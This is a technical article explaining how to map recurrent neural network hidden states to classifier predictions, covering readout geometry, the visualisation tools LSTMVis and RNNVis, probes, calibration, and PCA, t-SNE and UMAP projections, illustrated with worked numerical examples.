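# Mapping the hidden states of recurrent neural networks to their predictions

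## Recurrent classifiers and their hidden states

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have applied these networks to text, speech, music and DNA. A recurrent classifier for film reviews, for instance, reads a review word by word and returns one of two classes, positive or negative. When it reaches the last word, the earlier words can affect the answer only through the hidden state, so explaining the answer requires examining that state.

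A hidden state with 100 numbers is a point in a hidden-state space with 100 axes, one for each hidden unit. If a researcher runs a few hundred reviews through the network and saves the hidden state after every word, the saved states form a cloud of tens of thousands of points. Mapping hidden states to predictions means finding which parts of the cloud go with which output, and how the hidden state moves between those parts as the network reads a review.

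### The update and the readout

Two formulas describe the whole model. The update produces a new hidden state from the old one and the current input:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is a vector that represents the t-th word, h_{t−1} is the hidden state after the previous word, and F is a function whose weights are learned in training. The network applies the same F, with the same weights, at every step. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) sets out the simplest design step by step. In that design, F multiplies h_{t−1} by a weight matrix U and x_t by a weight matrix V, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function g, so that h_t = g(Uh_{t−1} + Vx_t). The initial state h_0 is usually a vector of zeros, and a common choice for g is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Because each hidden state is computed from the one before it, h_t can depend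 on words any distance back, but in practice old information fades, as the example below shows.

The readout turns a hidden state into scores:

y = Wh + b

The matrix W has one row per class, the readout vector of that class, and b adds a constant to each score. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For K classes, the probability of class i is

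p_i = exp(y_i) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_K))

With only two classes a single logit is enough. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−y)), turns it into the probability of one class, and the other class gets the remainder; a logit of zero means 0.5. Both cases occur in Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*. Their classifier for film reviews from the IMDB collection has one sigmoid output, and their classifier for Reuters business news has five softmax outputs, one for each topic. (One passage of the article calls the single output a softmax. That must be a slip, because a softmax over one number always returns 1.)

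Networks differ in when they use the readout. A review classifier uses it once, after the last word. A network that tags each word's part of speech uses it at every step, as does a language model, which predicts the next word from the words so far. This difference affects how to interpret the hidden states, because a model that predicts at every step has been trained directly on the output from each state. If a model predicts only at the end, training corrects only the output from the last state and shapes earlier states through their effect on it. A researcher can still apply the readout halfway through a review. Garcia and colleagues do this throughout and call the result the expected prediction, meaning the output the model would give if the sequence ended there.

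### A four-word review

Xu's course slides, *Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduce the subject with the phrase "the movie was great", which is short enough to follow through a network by hand. The example network here has two hidden units and invented weights. At each step, the first unit adds 0.8 times its previous value, 0.2 times the second unit's previous value and the first number in the word's vector. The second unit adds half its previous value and the second number in the word's vector. Each unit's new value is the tanh of its sum.

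| Step | Word | Word vector | Hidden state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | (0.0, 0.1) | (0.00, 0.10) |
| 2 | movie | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.12, 0.57) |
| 3 | was | (0.0, −0.2) | (0.21, 0.09) |
| 4 | great | (1.2, 0.3) | (0.88, 0.33) |

Let the readout vector for "positive" be (3, −1) and the constant −0.5. The logit after the last word is 3 × 0.88 − 0.33 − 0.5 = 1.81, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.86. If the last word is "awful", with the vector (−1.2, 0.3), the final state is (−0.77, 0.33) and the probability of "positive" drops to 0.04.

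Word order also matters. When the same four words are reordered as "great was the movie", the final hidden state is (0.44, 0.56) and the probability is only about 0.57. The first unit is at 0.83 right after "great", but the next three updates reduce it to roughly half that. A trained network would have better weights, but it would still have to preserve useful information through every update, because a simple recurrent network rewrites its entire hidden state at each step.

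### Gates and the cell state

Gated networks reduce this problem. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiplies another vector element by element. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second state vector, the cell state c_t. A forget gate controls how much of the old cell state is kept, an input gate controls how much new content is added, and an output gate controls how much of the cell state, after a tanh, passes into the hidden state h_t. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no cell state. Its update gate mixes the old hidden state with a new candidate, and its reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into that candidate.

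The readout of an LSTM uses the hidden state h_t but not the cell state c_t directly. Two sequences can therefore have the same hidden state, and so the same prediction, but different cell states. Their predictions can then differ after the next word, even if that word is the same. A map of hidden states alone includes everything that determines the LSTM's current output but omits the cell state, which also affects the next one.

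Some researchers prefer the cell state for this reason. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) analysed cell states whenever their network was an LSTM, reasoning that the cell state holds the long-term memory. They compared an ungated network with an LSTM of the same size, two layers of 600 units, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text. The ungated network's memory changed strongly at nearly every word, while the LSTM's changes were sparser, which Ming and colleagues suggest may help an LSTM to remember for longer. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, also found cell states easier to work with. They use "hidden state" loosely, for either the hidden state or the cell state vector and often for a single component of it, which can confuse readers moving between papers.

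### Why single units were not enough

The most obvious way to look inside such a network is to plot the value of one hidden unit along the text. Sometimes this works very well. Both Ming and colleagues and Strobelt and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Karpathy and others found units that track quotation marks or the start of a web address. In their own experiments, Strobelt and colleagues found units that switched on at the beginning of a familiar chord progression in pop songs and off when it resolved. But for text and biological sequences they rarely found a unit with a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas.

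Hidden states are hard to interpret because the information is spread across many units. Ming and colleagues observed that a word usually changes almost every unit, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. The readout then combines the units, since each logit is a weighted sum over all of them. In the small network above, the second unit is 0.57 after "movie" and 0.33 after "great", but neither value determines the prediction without the first unit's value. Plotting all the units at once doesn't help much either. Strobelt and colleagues draw each unit as a line across the text, and they concede that the whole plot becomes hard to analyse with more than 500 units.

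### Elman's plots of sentence paths

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) fed a network's hidden state back into it as a memory, a design now called the simple recurrent network. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained such a network, with 70 hidden units, to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar with 23 vocabulary items. The network failed when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and added relative clauses in stages.

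Elman then traced each sentence's path through the 70-dimensional space. Because the directions of interest need not line up with any unit, he used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the first ones follow the directions in which the points vary most. Along the second new axis, "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" separate at the first word and come together again after the verb, when the number of the subject no longer matters. When the clause "who boys chase" follows the subject, the two paths stay apart until the main verb. A network needs such a separation to choose between "chase" and "chases" several words later. On another pair of axes, a relative clause repeats the path of the main clause but is displaced from it, and a clause within that clause is displaced again. This encoding of depth degraded after about three levels.

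These plots already contain the central idea of the later maps, that a sentence is a path through the space of hidden states and that position in this space carries information the network can use. But Elman warned that a linear method may give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear computation. He also chose his axes by looking through the components for ones that showed something, and the plot of relative clauses uses the first and the eleventh. Ten other components account for more of the variation than the eleventh, so the plot shows that the hidden states contain information about depth but gives little indication of how prominent it is. The plots also follow only a handful of sentences, and do not show the whole cloud of hidden states or what the network would predict at each point in it.

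### LSTMVis and RNNVis

In LSTMVis, which Strobelt and colleagues first released in June 2016, the user picks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the units whose values stay above that threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches the data for other stretches of text in which largely the same units are on, ranks them by the size of the overlap and lists the top 50. With a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, the phrase "a very marked improvement" matched only other noun phrases. The researchers followed this up outside the tool and found that the on-off patterns of noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. In their view, such matches supply clues for further analysis but cannot confirm a hypothesis.

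RNNVis, a tool by Ming and colleagues, instead measures how each word changes the hidden units. The hidden state starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of the changes at each step, Δh_t = h_t − h_{t−1}. The part of a logit that depends on the hidden state therefore splits into one term per word, the dot product of the readout vector and Δh_t. In the four-word review, the terms are −0.10 for "the", −0.11 for "movie", 0.75 for "was" and 1.78 for "great". Only about 0.20 of the 0.75 for "was" comes from the word's own vector, (0.0, −0.2), which lowers the second unit, a unit the readout weights negatively. The rest comes from the value already in that unit. The unit keeps only half of its old value, which adds about 0.29, and a fifth of the old value passes into the first unit and raises it, which adds about 0.26. The split is exact, but each word's term also includes changes to the older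 contents of the memory at that step.

The same word also produces different changes in different contexts. Ming and colleagues therefore average Δh_t (or the change in the cell state) over all occurrences of a word. They then group units and words together, so that a cluster of units appears next to the words that change it most. In one case study, a GRU for restaurant reviews gave two clusters, one of positive and one of negative words, but "bad" and "worst" were missing. Positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by about three to one in the training data. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

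### The gap that remained

Garcia and colleagues reviewed these tools in 2021 and concluded that, to the best of their knowledge, none showed how hidden states are distributed in their high-dimensional space and how regions of that space correspond to prediction values. They added that the tools did not evaluate how each input step affects the hidden state or the final prediction.

The second complaint seems too strong, since the average response in RNNVis measures a word's effect on the hidden state, and its derivation begins with the probability of a class. The first complaint holds up better for the two tools they discuss. LSTMVis compares patterns of units, and RNNVis groups the units themselves, so neither displays the hidden states as points in one common space. Strobelt and colleagues tried projecting the whole collection of hidden states but gave up because, on large datasets, these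 overviews revealed few interpretable patterns. But they deliberately worked from the hidden states rather than the prediction output, and their main examples were language models, whose output at each step is a distribution over an entire vocabulary. A review classifier with one sigmoid output is a much easier case, because the readout assigns every point in the space a single number between 0 and 1.

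## How each hidden state gets a prediction value

Colouring a map by prediction requires a value for every saved hidden state, and the simplest way to get one is to apply the classifier's own readout. Garcia and colleagues first train the network, then run N test sequences of T steps each through it and save the hidden state after every step. They apply the readout to all T × N saved states to get each state's expected prediction. Their maps use the first 100 IMDB reviews and the first 500 Reuters articles. If each of the 100 reviews had 200 words, there would be 20,000 states. For a network with 100 units, these can be stored in a table with one row per state and one column per unit. One matrix multiplication and a sigmoid then convert the table into expected predictions, without running the network again.

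In the four-word review from the previous section, with readout vector (3, −1) and constant −0.5, the expected prediction is 0.35 after "the", 0.33 after "movie", 0.51 after "was" and 0.86 after "great". The model would also return 0.51 for the review "the movie was", because a network that reads from left to right reaches the same state after three words whether or not a fourth follows. A bidirectional network also reads from right to left, so its states depend on later words. To get equivalent values for such models, Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, fed them longer and longer beginnings of each sentence and recorded the output each time.

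The word "expected" can mislead, because the 0.51 is neither an average over the ways the review might continue nor a forecast of the final output.

### Outputs from unfinished sequences

The training loss for a review classifier depends only on its output after the last word. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At earlier steps, the network may therefore hold evidence in a form that affects the readout only after a few more hidden-state updates. This is less of a problem for beginnings that read like complete texts, unlike "The movie was", because training has included similar final states.

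Madureira and Schlangen tested five models trained on complete sentences, including a left-to-right LSTM, on ten English datasets. Four of the datasets required a single label for the whole sentence, such as positive or negative. The models changed their answers more often and reached their final answer later on these four than when they tagged individual words. A changed label isn't necessarily a mistake, since the next word may be real evidence for the other class. The metrics also compare each partial output with the model's own final output, so they measure stability and are a poor guide to correctness.

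In a second experiment, Madureira and Schlangen cut training sentences off at random points. On all tasks but one, partial outputs became steadier and agreed more often with the final output. But the LSTM's accuracy on complete sentences fell from 82.2% to 72.8% on one sentiment dataset and from 96.9% to 93.1% on a set of air travel requests. It rose slightly on another set of user requests. One plausible cause of the losses is that a shortened sentence keeps its original label even when the cut removes the words that justified it. Retraining is also awkward for explaining an existing classifier, because the retrained network has different hidden states.

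The output just after a strong word can overstate that word's lasting contribution, even in a good classifier. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) fed sentiment words to a GRU trained on Yelp reviews and followed each with empty padding tokens. The logit moved a long way at first, then fell back to a steady value over about 50 steps. An expected prediction from the middle of a review therefore includes some effect of recent words that will have faded by the end. Adding 50 padding tokens to every test review lowered accuracy by only 0.05%, so the fading hardly affects the final decision.

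Some newer networks are designed to produce an answer at every step. *SpikCTU* (2026) describes a spoken-command recogniser that computes logits at each step and either combines them into a final output or stops once an answer is certain enough. The argument for this design is that later steps can correct an early wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the output of a classifier that uses only its last state does not show either change. Expected predictions let a researcher look for both changes in an ordinary classifier, as long as the early values have some meaning.

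### Decision regions in the full space

Where the readout is a single linear layer, the shape of its decision regions follows exactly from the weights. With one sigmoid output and readout vector w, the border between the classes is the set of states at which the logit is zero:

w·h + b = 0

For two hidden units the border is a line, for three a plane, and for 100 a flat 99-dimensional surface, called a hyperplane. It divides the hidden-state space into two half-spaces, one per class. A state's distance from the border is the absolute value of its logit divided by the length of w, so all states with the same probability lie on a surface parallel to the border. In the four-word example, w has length 3.16, and the state after "great", with a logit of 1.81, lies 0.57 from the border. A softmax with two outputs is equivalent to one sigmoid output whose readout vector is the difference of the two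 softmax readout vectors, r_1 − r_2.

For several classes, the readout assigns a state to class i if y_i is larger than every other logit. Classes i and j tie where

(r_i − r_j)·h + b_i − b_j = 0

This is again a hyperplane, perpendicular to the difference of the two readout vectors. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the predicted class. The region of class i is therefore the intersection of the half-spaces where y_i exceeds the logit y_j of each other class j. This region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) includes a short proof. If y_i exceeds y_j at two states, then at any point between them the difference y_i − y_j is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is also positive.

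No class can therefore have two separate regions. If a flat map coloured by predicted class shows one class in two areas with another class between them, the projection created the split, because the readout assigns every hidden state on a straight line between two states of a class to that same class. A class can also have no region, a possibility that *Data-Free/Data-Sparse Softmax Parameter Estimation with Structured Class Geometries* (2018) allows for in its account of softmax models. Suppose a network with one hidden unit sorts reviews into bad, middling and good, with readout weights −1, 0 and 1. If all the constants are zero, "middling" never scores above both other classes. A constant of 0.5 for "middling" gives it the region between −0.5 and 0.5.

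If the constants are zero or very small, each class's region is a cone with its tip at the origin, because halving a hidden state halves every logit and keeps the classes in the same order. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) describes such cones, each aligned with the weight vector of its class, in the last layer of image classifiers. The direction of a state then determines its class, and its length affects only the probability of that class.

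All of this depends on using a single linear layer to compute the logits from the hidden state. With a nonlinear layer between them, the regions can have curved boundaries and split into separate pieces. Garcia and colleagues left out further layers because they would have had to analyze those layers too. The regions cover the whole hidden-state space, but the hidden units of the networks described here stay between −1 and 1, and real texts reach only a small part of the space within those limits. The readout still computes prediction probabilities for every point, including points that no text can reach.

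### Directions that do not affect the present output

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Subtracting y_N from every logit gives

p_i = exp(y_i − y_N) / (exp(y_1 − y_N) + … + exp(y_{N−1} − y_N) + 1)

The output of an N-class model therefore depends on only N − 1 differences, and each changes only when the hidden state moves along the corresponding vector r_i − r_N. Moving the state at right angles to all of these vectors does not change the current output. With 100 units and five classes, at least 96 independent directions have no effect on the current output. With 100 units and one sigmoid output, 99 have no effect, and only movement along w changes the output.

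An invented network with three hidden units and three classes shows the consequences for distances. Let all the constants be zero and the readout vectors be

r_A = (2, 0, 0), r_B = (−1, √3, 0), r_C = (−1, −√3, 0)

All three vectors have length 2 and lie in the plane of the first two units, at 120 degrees to one another. The hidden states P, Q and R then give these outputs:

| State | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C | Class |
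|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | 1.00, −0.15, −0.85 | 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 | A |
| Q = (0.5, 0.2, −0.9) | 1.00, −0.15, −0.85 | 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 | A |
| R = (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.20, 0.25, −0.45 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 | B |

The distance between two hidden states does not reliably show how much their predictions differ. P and Q are 1.8 apart but have identical outputs, because they differ only in the third unit, which doesn't affect the output. P and R are only 0.4 apart, but the readout assigns them to different classes. The border between A and B is the plane 3h_1 − √3h_2 = 0, which is 0.33 from P, and R is just across it.

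The three borders meet along the axis of the third unit. Viewed along that axis, the regions are three equal sectors around a point, which *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares to the Mercedes-Benz logo. A map that colours states only by their most likely class would give R the same colour as a state deep inside region B. The certainty score in SpikCTU would distinguish them. It divides the entropy of the probabilities by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, so it is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one class has all the probability. P scores 0.24 and R scores 0.04.

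For the same reason, only differences between logits at the same state are safe to interpret in a softmax model. Adding (0, 0, 5) to all three readout vectors doesn't change any probability in the table, but it changes the logit for A to 5.5 at P and −3.5 at Q. A plot of that logit alone would show a drop of 9 from P to Q, even though the two states have identical predictions.

Trained networks can come close to the geometry of this example. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) describes GRUs trained on an artificial language with three classes, in which each phrase belongs to the class whose evidence words appear most often. More than 97% of the variance of the hidden states lay in two dimensions. The states filled an almost equilateral triangle, and the readout vectors had nearly equal lengths and pointed to its corners. News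 articles in three categories gave a less regular triangle. The paper attributes the missing third dimension to the softmax, which discards the total amount of evidence and keeps only the relative amounts. When several labels can apply to one text, each label has an independent yes-or-no output, so the total is not discarded. A network that tagged comments for admiration and approval therefore used two dimensions, whereas a choice between two exclusive classes needs only one.

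In those networks the states vary mostly in the directions that the output depends on. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) reports that, in networks trained on neuroscience tasks, the readout vectors lay in the directions of largest variation when the output weights were small, but at right angles to them when the weights were large. In networks of the second kind, most of the movement of the hidden state barely affected the output, so a map that preserves the largest variation could show much structure that has little to do with the present prediction.

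That structure may still affect the prediction a few words later. The Yelp network added up positive and negative words by moving its hidden state along a line aligned with the readout vector. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the state at right angles to this line, which changed how far the next words moved the logit. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the components of the state in these directions at every step, the network no longer handled negation and emphasis properly, but it still added up positive and negative words. Two states with the same expected prediction can thus lead to different predictions after the same next word.

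### Other labels for the same states

Garcia and colleagues also let users colour each state by the true class of its sequence instead of by the readout, which helps users find areas where the model goes wrong. But this class describes the whole text, so the same state can get different colours. A positive and a negative review that both begin with "the" produce the same hidden state after the first word. Mixed colours among early states are therefore weak evidence about the model's quality, because no classifier could separate the two reviews at that stage.

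A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains on the stored hidden states once the network's own training is finished. Its target can be anything the researcher has labels for, such as the true class, the network's eventual answer or the part of speech of the next word. A probe trained on the eventual answer comes closer to a forecast than the expected prediction does. With controls, a successful probe can show that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because the probe's weights are not part of the network.

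Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019), in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, used probes to give every vector inside an LSTM a probability distribution over the next word, which they called its Predictive Semantic Encoding. Their network had two layers of 300 units and predicted the next word in Penn Treebank sentences, from a vocabulary of 14,787 words. They distinguished 17 kinds of vector, including the word vector, the gates and the parts of the memory, and trained a separate linear classifier for each kind. Their tool draws each distribution as a small bar chart of the most likely words, beside a rectangle whose colour stands for a part of speech and turns paler as the probability spreads over several parts of speech.

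One example sentence contains the words "she emphasized". After the network reads "she", the encoding of the long-term memory, the part of the old cell state that survives the forget gate, still points mostly to nouns. Once the network adds the new content, the encoding of the cell state points to verbs. The expected prediction cannot show this change because the network's readout applies only to the finished hidden state.

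Sawatzky and colleagues measured G's accuracy by its perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability given to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. On the second layer's hidden state, G reached 70, against 66.5 for the network's own output. G therefore approximates the readout well for that vector, although the readout itself is exact and requires no extra work. For the second layer's cell state and long-term memory, the perplexity was several orders of magnitude higher than for any other vector. Sawatzky and colleagues conclude that these vectors carry information across time, and that the output gate must select from this information before it indicates the next word.

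That fits the design of an LSTM, but the perplexities are suspiciously high. A uniform guess over the vocabulary has a perplexity of 14,787, and values several orders of magnitude above the rest would exceed that. The probes for these two vectors must have given very low probabilities to words that occurred. A classifier could avoid this by ignoring its input. The result may therefore depend on how Sawatzky and colleagues fitted the probes as well as on what the cell state contains.

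### Confidence and calibration

Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but they may not match how often the model is right. In a calibrated model they do match, so 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that many networks of the time were poorly calibrated, usually because they were too confident. They attributed much of the miscalibration to the training loss. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the outputs more extreme. During one phase of training, an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities on test data got worse.

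An accurate network can still be overconfident, because its probabilities can change without moving the borders between regions. Multiplying all the readout weights and constants by 3 leaves every border in place but raises the probability of class A at state P from 0.68 to 0.97. To correct overconfidence, Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit the probabilities to held-out examples. With the original weights, a temperature of 2 gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20 at P. Every state keeps its predicted class, so only the shades within the regions on a map change.

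Guo and colleagues measured the problem by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. For a TreeLSTM, a recurrent network that combines words along a parse tree, the gap on sentences from film reviews was 6.63%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.84%. A small word-averaging network for Reuters news had a gap of only 0.85% before any correction. Overconfidence is common but not universal, so a researcher has to measure it for each model.

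These measurements concern complete inputs. A temperature fitted to the last states of reviews may not suit the states after ten words, where the right confidence may be much lower. Research on machine translation suggests that training on unfinished inputs can help. *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (2026) describes models that must decide, partway through a sentence, whether their translation so far is safe to release, meaning that it matches their own translation of the complete sentence. Training on partial sentences reduced the calibration error of that decision by 48–55% where the model had seen at most 30% of the source, and further training on full sentences alone did not explain the gain. The test concerns stability, and a stable translation can still be wrong. For a review classifier, a researcher can check calibration against the true labels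 by grouping the stored expected predictions by step and counting, for instance, how many of the reviews at 0.8 after ten words are positive.

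## Drawing the high-dimensional space on a plane

Each hidden state of a 100-unit review network has 100 coordinates and a colour based on the expected prediction from the readout. To draw the states on a plane, a projection reduces the 100 coordinates to two. Some information is always lost, because a plane cannot reproduce all the distances between points that spread out in many directions. Garcia and colleagues drew all their maps with t-SNE and left open which projection best suits a given model. The choice of projection determines which comparisons between points on the map are reliable.

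### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Elman used for his sentence paths, keeps as much of the spread of the points as a flat projection can. It starts from the average h̄ of the m saved states and the covariance matrix

C = Σ_i (h_i − h̄)(h_i − h̄)ᵀ / (m − 1)

This matrix has one row and one column per hidden unit. The diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the entry for two different units is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Along any direction v of length 1, the variance of the states is vᵀCv. The direction with the largest variance is an eigenvector of C, a vector that C stretches without turning:

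C v = λ v

The factor λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance along v. The first component v_1 has the largest eigenvalue, and v_2 has the largest among the directions at right angles to v_1. Each state then gets the coordinates

z = (v_1·(h − h̄), v_2·(h − h̄))

and the map keeps a share (λ_1 + λ_2) / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … ) of the total variance.

The network passed through four states as it read the review "the movie was great". Each state has two units, so PCA can reduce the states from a plane to a line. The two units have variances of 0.156 and 0.052 and a covariance of 0.016. The first component is (0.99, 0.15) and accounts for 76% of the variance. On that line, the states after "the", "movie", "was" and "great" lie at −0.32, −0.14, −0.12 and 0.58. The states after "movie" and "was" almost coincide there, although they are 0.49 apart in the plane and have expected predictions of 0.33 and 0.51.

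PCA can only understate the distance between two states, because dropping coordinates never lengthens a distance. States that are far apart on a PCA map are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but states that look close may also be far apart.

The share of variance that the map captures indicates how large such errors can be. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied PCA to all the states that an LSTM visited while reading 1,000 test reviews from Yelp. The first two or three components held about 90% of the variance. The same reviews produced a much higher-dimensional cloud in an untrained network, so training had reduced the dimensionality. The paper's map shows the density of states for positive and negative reviews, with an arrow for the readout vector and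 a dashed line where the readout is zero. A flat map of a network like this one loses little of the variance, but it can still lose a direction that matters to the prediction if the states vary little along it, as in the networks with large output weights in the previous section.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. It gives up on preserving all distances and tries to keep each point's close neighbours close. For every state i, it first converts the distances d_ij to the other states into probabilities:

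p_{j|i} = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The width σ_i determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user does not set it directly but chooses a perplexity, which works as an effective number of neighbours:

Perp_i = 2^{H_i}, where H_i = −Σ_j p_{j|i} log₂ p_{j|i}

The program then searches for the σ_i that gives this perplexity. For the state after "was" in the four-word review, a width σ_i of 0.3 gives probabilities of 0.71 for the state after "the", 0.24 for "movie" and 0.05 for "great", for a perplexity of 2.1. With a width of 0.1, nearly all the probability goes to "the" and the perplexity is close to 1. The more crowded the area around a state, the smaller its σ_i, so the method discards differences in density at this first step.

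Averaging the two directions gives one value per pair, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2m. On the plane, where state i has the position y_i, closeness follows a different curve with a heavier tail:

q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹

The program then moves the points to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

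At each step, two points attract each other if p_ij is greater than q_ij and repel each other if it is smaller. The two kinds of error affect the sum very differently. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, close in the full space but too far apart on the map, adds 0.023 to the sum. Swapping the two values gives a term of −0.0023. Drawing distant points too close together increases the sum only because all the q_ij must add up to 1, so a larger q_ij for one pair leaves less for the others.

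A t-SNE map is most reliable for showing which states are close neighbours in the full space. The heavy tail of the distribution it uses on the plane lets moderately distant points move far apart, which makes room but also widens the gaps between groups. Gap sizes, group sizes and group densities on the map have no fixed relation to those in the full space. The axes have no meaning, and a different random start can give a different arrangement.

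Garcia and colleagues saw what seemed to be a low-dimensional manifold on their t-SNE map of the film reviews, a curve or sheet inside the 100-dimensional space that runs continuously from negative to positive predictions. The map alone cannot establish this, because t-SNE draws any data in two dimensions. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) also describes a 2018 result that t-SNE is better at showing clusters than manifolds, which it usually fails to reveal. The PCA variances reported by Maheswaranathan and colleagues are better evidence for a low-dimensional cloud, though they come from different networks.

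UMAP, a method from 2018, also works from neighbourhoods. In the version that Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, give, the closeness of j to i is

v = exp(−max(d_ij² − ρ_i, 0) / σ_i)

where ρ_i is the squared distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always has a closeness of 1. UMAP merges the values for the two directions, v and v′, into v + v′ − vv′. On the plane, closeness is 1 / (1 + a|y_i − y_j|^{2b}) with two adjustable constants. The values don't have to add up to 1 over all pairs, because UMAP treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question. According to *Reviewer #2* (2025), a comparison of the two methods, they differ mainly in how they arrange the points on the plane and much less in how they model the original neighbourhoods. UMAP is usually faster, but the same cautions about gaps and densities apply.

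### Strings, padding and new sequences

Projection methods ignore the fact that a recurrent network's states come in sequences. If the hidden state changes little at most words, the nearest neighbours of the state after word 80 may be the states after words 79 and 81. In t-SNE with a perplexity of 30, nearly all of a state's effective neighbours could then come from the same review. t-SNE would tend to draw that review as a separate string, even if other reviews pass through the same part of the full space. A researcher can test for this by measuring what share of each state's nearest neighbours belong to its own sequence. If the share is high, saving only every tenth state or excluding neighbours from the same stretch of text gives a better picture of how reviews relate to each other. PCA avoids this problem because it does not use neighbourhoods, but long reviews still have more weight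 than short ones because they contribute more states.

Padding can distort both kinds of map. Saving T × N states requires sequences of equal length, so software usually cuts long texts and fills short ones with empty tokens. Suppose 100 reviews average 200 words and the program pads them to 500 steps. Then 30,000 of the 50,000 saved states come from padding steps. If the padding comes first, all reviews still in their padding have exactly the same state at a given step, because the network has read nothing else yet. If it comes last, each review adds many states near the value at which its hidden state settles. Some programs skip the padded steps and repeat the last state, which produces exact copies. In PCA, these points shift the average and inflate the variance along the directions that separate them from real text.

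For t-SNE, exact copies also interfere with the perplexity. If 100 reviews begin with the same word, each of the 100 identical states has 99 neighbours at distance zero. Its perplexity is then at least 99 at any Gaussian width, so the program cannot reach a setting of 30. The simplest remedy is to remove padded steps and keep one copy of each duplicate state before fitting the map, recording how many states each remaining point represents.

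Placing a sequence that was not in the original sample requires a rule. With PCA, the rule is the formula for z, using the stored average and components. t-SNE produces only a list of positions and no formula, and *SDBM* (Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2022) points out that it typically can't place new points. Running it again with the new sequence included may rearrange the whole map. UMAP can keep the old points fixed and search for the position where a new state's closeness to them best matches its closeness in the full space. Another option is to train a small neural network to imitate the finished projection, though the result is less accurate. In all these cases, a new state unlike any of the old ones still gets a position on the map, and nothing in the drawing marks it as unusual.

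### False and missing neighbours

A false neighbour is close on the map but not in the full space, and a missing neighbour is close in the full space but not on the map. Two measures by Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski count these errors separately. For each state i, take its k nearest points on the map and let U_i be those that are not among its k nearest in the full space. If r(i, j) is the rank of j among the neighbours of i in the full space, with 1 for the nearest, trustworthiness is

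T(k) = 1 − 2 / (mk(2m − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j∈U_i} (r(i, j) − k)

Each false neighbour thus costs more the further down the true ranking it lies. Continuity does the same for missing neighbours. Let V_i contain the k nearest points in the full space that are not among the k nearest on the map, and let s(i, j) be the rank on the map:

C(k) = 1 − 2 / (mk(2m − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j∈V_i} (s(i, j) − k)

As long as k is less than half of m, the factor in front scales both measures to run from 0 to 1, and a perfect map scores 1 on both.

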